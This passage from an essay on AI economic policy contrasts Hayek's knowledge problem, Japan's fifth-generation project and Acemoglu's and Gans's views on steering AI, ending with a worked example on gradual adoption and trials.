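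Companies can capture sharing schemes too. A global fund that collected donations from technology companies might spend much of the money on those companies' chips and cloud services. The UN's plan would let outsiders advise the fund "without undue preponderance of commercial interests", but the people who understand the equipment best often work for the companies that sell it.

### What planners cannot know

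Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central authority can gather the knowledge it would need to run an economy, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is about particular times and places. For example, a nurse knows things a ministry doesn't, such as which form wastes her morning. If AI is cheap and open to all, she can try it on that form without first persuading anyone to make paperwork a national priority.

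Deliberate coordination can fail when planners choose the wrong technology. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project, costing roughly $400 million, to build "fifth-generation" computers for AI. Its planners bet on programs that reason by logical rules, running on specialised machines. The project trained many researchers but had little commercial success, and the field later went in another direction. The chips that made modern AI practical came from companies trying to improve video games.

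However, public money also sustained research on neural networks, the method behind today's models. Canadian grants supported Geoffrey Hinton and others through years when few companies were interested. A government doesn't have to know which idea will succeed if it funds several, and it can offer a prize for a result, such as a working malaria vaccine, without choosing how to achieve it. Hayek's objection applies much more strongly to officials who pick the method.

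Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disagree about how far society should steer AI. Acemoglu still thinks that today's choices will decide whether AI helps workers (*AI Is Not Improving Productivity*, Me, Myself, and AI, 2026). He wants democratic institutions to have a say in those choices, because otherwise a few companies will make them. Taxes already favour machines over workers, so leaving policy unchanged would preserve that bias.

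Gans doubts that anyone can tell in advance which tools will help workers. He, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb pointed out in 2023 that automating one person's skill can create opportunities for many others. Navigation software made London taxi drivers' years of memorising streets less valuable, but it also let many people without that knowledge earn money by driving. An official told to support tools that help workers could reasonably have supported or rejected the software.

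Acemoglu and Gans also disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in a theoretical model that society should adopt a powerful technology gradually, while learning about its risks, if the technology may do lasting damage. Gans replied that some harms come to light only when people use the technology, so society may learn nothing about them by waiting.

Suppose an AI tool has a 90% chance of being worth $10 million a year and a 10% chance of doing $200 million of harm a year, and one year of use would reveal which. If a government can then withdraw a harmful tool, Gans is right, because adoption is worth $70 million on average over ten years ($90 million of expected benefit minus $20 million of expected harm in the first year). If nobody can withdraw it, Acemoglu is right, because the expected harm grows to $200 million and adoption loses $110 million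 on average.

A trial can often do better than either full adoption or waiting. If a tenth of the users try the tool for a year before everyone else gets it for the next ten years, the expected harm falls to $2 million and nearly all of the benefit remains. A trial suits an AI tutor, which a school can stop using at the end of term. Trials work less well for effects that appear only when everyone adopts a technology at once, such as a fall in wages across a profession. For those effects, Acemoglu has the stronger case for choosing a direction early.
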